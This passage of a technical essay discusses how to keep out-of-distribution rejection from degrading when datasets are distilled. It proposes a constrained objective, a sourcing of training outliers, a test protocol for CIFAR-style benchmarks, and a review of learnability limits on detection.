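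### A limit on lost rejection

Putting the pieces together gives

$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[L_{\text{cls}}(\theta_a^{\mathcal{S}})+\mu L_{\text{level}}(\theta_a^{\mathcal{S}})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{s,o}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[A_{s,o}(\theta_a^{\mathcal{T}})-A_{s,o}(\theta_a^{\mathcal{S}})\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is an architecture, $s$ a detection score and $o$ a family of outliers. $\theta_a^{\mathcal{T}}$ and $\theta_a^{\mathcal{S}}$ are the weights after training on the full data and on the distilled set. $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss on real images, $L_{\text{level}}$ is either the margin term or the matching term, and $\mu$ is its weight. $A_{s,o}$ is AUROC, which the pairwise loss replaces during optimisation. If $\varepsilon$ is 10 points, Set A passes and Set B fails, regardless of their accuracies.

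With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, TrustDD's weighted sum lets a big enough gain in classification offset any loss of rejection. A limit on that loss prevents this. Measuring the loss relative to the full-data model also keeps the limit realistic, because a model trained on a hundred images doesn't have to reject foxes better than one trained on 50,000. But if the full-data model also fails to reject noise, the distilled set can fail on noise and still pass. Easy families therefore need a fixed minimum too, such as an AUROC of 90 on noise.

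Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, published a constrained objective of this kind for ordinary training. Their method, WOODS, minimises the share of outliers accepted, subject to limits on known inputs rejected and on classification error. These are the three errors in the combined risk, with two of them turned into limits. WOODS replaces the counts with smooth losses and solves the problem with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for each limit. If a loss exceeds its limit by $u$, the pressure to reduce it is

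$$\max(0,\;v+bu)$$

where $v$ is a multiplier that grows while the violation lasts and $b$ is the strength of the penalty. With $v=1$ and $b=10$, the pressure is 1.5 at an excess of 0.05 and 2 at an excess of 0.1. It is zero if the loss is 0.2 below its limit, so training can concentrate on something else. On CIFAR-100, WOODS had an FPR95 7.36 points lower than outlier exposure.

Gradient matching and trajectory matching never measure how a finished network performs, so they produce no value to compare with the limit. One workaround would be to keep TrustDD and give each outlier family its own weight. Every few hundred updates, the distiller would train several fresh networks on the current set, measure lost rejection for each family, and raise the weight of any family over the limit. These networks train on only a few hundred images, so the checks should add little to the total compute.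 Raising a weight may not be enough, though, if the distilled set has no room left for another kind of outlier.

### Where the training outliers could come from

The proposed objective needs several families of outliers, and near-OOD families are hard to collect. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) warns that training outliers generally differ from the ones a model receives later, and that the model can remain overconfident on the later ones.

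One source of outliers is the unlabelled data that a deployed system receives, which WOODS uses. Suppose 10% of those inputs are outliers, and the system accepts 95% of the known inputs and 40% of the outliers, or 89.5% of all inputs. If training holds acceptance of known inputs at 95% and lowers the total to 87.5%, acceptance of outliers must have fallen to 20%. Nobody has to label the outliers. But this only works after deployment, and a distiller may have no access to the recipient's data.

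Generative models can produce outliers in advance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to write outliers for text classifiers. They put examples of the known data in the prompt to produce near outliers. For far outliers, the model wrote a few examples of its own and then used them as a guide.

On far outliers, such as maths problems given to a classifier for toxic comments, FPR95 fell to zero. Near outliers were harder to detect. For a classifier of harmful chatbot answers, FPR95 on two groups of other harms was 56% and 66%. Training on real examples from the same groups gave 22% and 51%, and MSP without any outliers gave 90% and 93%. Accuracy on the known classes differs between outlier sets, which suggests that Abbas and colleagues trained a separate model for each set, with outliers written to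 resemble it. If so, the results are weak evidence of how well a model would detect kinds of outliers that its training outliers weren't written to resemble.

For a distilled set of CIFAR-10, an image generator could supply unfamiliar objects such as foxes, tractors and bicycles, with some categories held back for testing. The network might learn to recognise the generator's artefacts instead of the unfamiliar objects. The distiller could test for this by using the same generator to make images of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and ships. If the network rejects those too, it has probably learned to detect generated images.

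### A test protocol

The following protocol would make results from different distilled sets comparable.

1. **Train references for every architecture.** One network should train on the full data and another on a random selection of real images as large as the distilled set. If the distilled set includes outliers, both references need outliers as well.
2. **Use several scores.** MSP, maximum logit and energy need nothing extra. A nearest-neighbour score should come with a note of which reference images it used.
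3. **Keep near and far outliers separate, and use neither in distillation.** For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is the obvious near test. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) follows this practice for full-data networks, reporting near and far AUROC separately and using dedicated validation splits to choose between scores.
4. **Report noise by itself.** In the TrustDD averages, noise changed which method appeared to be better.
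5. **Fix the threshold before testing.** It should come from held-out known images. The results should then give the share of known test images that pass, the share that pass and get a wrong label, and the share of each outlier family that passes.
6. **Report the spread across distilled sets and across networks.** These are different sources of variation.

The last point affects how to divide computation between distilling sets and training networks. Each of Ma and colleagues' averages combines 15 results from only three independent distillations. Suppose AUROC has a standard deviation of 2 points between sets and 1 point between networks trained on the same set. The standard error of the average is then $\sqrt{4/3+1/15}$, or 1.2 points. Treating all 15 results as independent would give 0.6, making the average look twice as precise as it is. Ten sets with two networks each would reduce the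 standard error to 0.7.

A fixed threshold can go out of date if, for example, a new camera lowers the scores of images from known classes. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) concludes that unlabelled data confound this kind of change with a rise in the number of outliers, so recalibrating the threshold on unlabelled inputs is risky. Whoever deploys the classifier will therefore need a fresh sample of inputs confirmed to belong to the known classes.

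### Can any objective cover all outliers?

No distillation objective can guarantee near-optimal OOD detection for every possible distribution of outliers. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that if outliers can follow any distribution, no algorithm that sees only known data is guaranteed to approach the lowest achievable risk as its training set grows. One reason is that known and OOD data can overlap. When the same image could be either, the best decision depends on how common outliers are, and the training data don't contain that information.

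Even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and a guarantee that relies on so large a number is no help with 50,000 photographs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so replacing the combined risk with a ranking measure doesn't avoid them.

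*GradPCA* (2025) states a simpler version, that for any detector there is some distribution of outliers on which it does no better than guessing. If a detector accepts 95% of known inputs, one can build a set of outliers with 95% from the region it accepts and 5% from the region it rejects, so it accepts outliers and known inputs at the same rate.

The results are more encouraging for far outliers. Fang and colleagues showed that detection is learnable under suitable conditions if some minimum distance separates outliers from known inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data required can depend on the distribution. Separation by a minimum distance is then always sufficient. If the known data also lie within a region of limited size, as images do, a single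 sample size works for every distribution, though it could be impractically large. Even under the relaxed definition, it isn't sufficient for outliers and known inputs simply not to overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

These theorems limit what anyone can claim for a distilled set, but they apply equally to full-data models. The proposed objective compares distilled-data models with full-data models, so it can still show that distillation has made rejection worse on a particular family. Training outliers also provide information that is absent under the theorems' assumptions, but they can't justify calling a distilled set "trustworthy" without naming the outliers it was tested on. Near outliers deserve the most caution, since Fang and colleagues think some of them may overlap with the known data.

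### Optimising for the test

A second objection is that a measure stops being informative once an algorithm optimises for it. If noise is one of the families in the limit, a good result on noise may show only that the network has learned to recognise noise. The TrustDD results already have this problem to some extent, because speckled training images resemble the test noise.

The usual remedy is to use separate outlier families for distillation, for choosing settings and for the final test. Ma and colleagues did part of this when they used SVHN to choose $\lambda$ for CIFAR and left it out of the CIFAR tests. A stricter version would rotate the families. With five families, this would mean distilling five times, leaving out a different family each time, and comparing AUROC on that family with the result when distillation included it. If textures score 85 when included and 70 when left out,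 15 points of the score depend on having seen textures during distillation, and 70 is the better estimate for a new kind of outlier.

Even held-out test sets become less reliable over time, because researchers publish the methods that happen to do well on them. New outlier datasets would help, and image generators make them easier to produce.

### Would a separate detector be simpler?

The distiller could send an ordinary distilled set along with a detector trained on the full data, with its threshold already set on real images. This is much like sending the teacher with a soft-labelled set. Fang and colleagues analyse the same two-part design, in which one function separates known inputs from outliers and another classifies the known ones. Abbas and colleagues tried a variant that adds a single layer to an existing classifier's features, which leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

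Sending a trained ConvNet adds only about as much data as TrustDD's 100 distilled outliers. The three-layer ConvNet for CIFAR-10 has about 320,000 weights, and 100 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain 307,200 numbers. A ConvNet trained with outliers would also reject far more out-of-distribution inputs, since the published AUROC for such a network is about 20 points above TrustDD's at ten images per class.

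An input that is easy for the detector can be difficult for the classifier. For example, a detector trained on the full data might accept an unusual photograph of a cat that the weaker classifier then labels a frog. The recipient would still need the classifier's own confidence to catch such mistakes, so a separate detector doesn't remove the need to measure how a network trained on the distilled set behaves.

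A recipient who can accept a trained detector could usually accept a trained classifier too, and the full-data ConvNet is far more accurate than one trained on the distilled set. For a single deployed system, sending the full-data model is better for both classification and outlier rejection. Building rejection into the distilled set makes more sense when the recipient has to train new networks, for instance to compare many designs. The designs may differ in how well they reject outliers, and a separate detector would give the same result for all of them.
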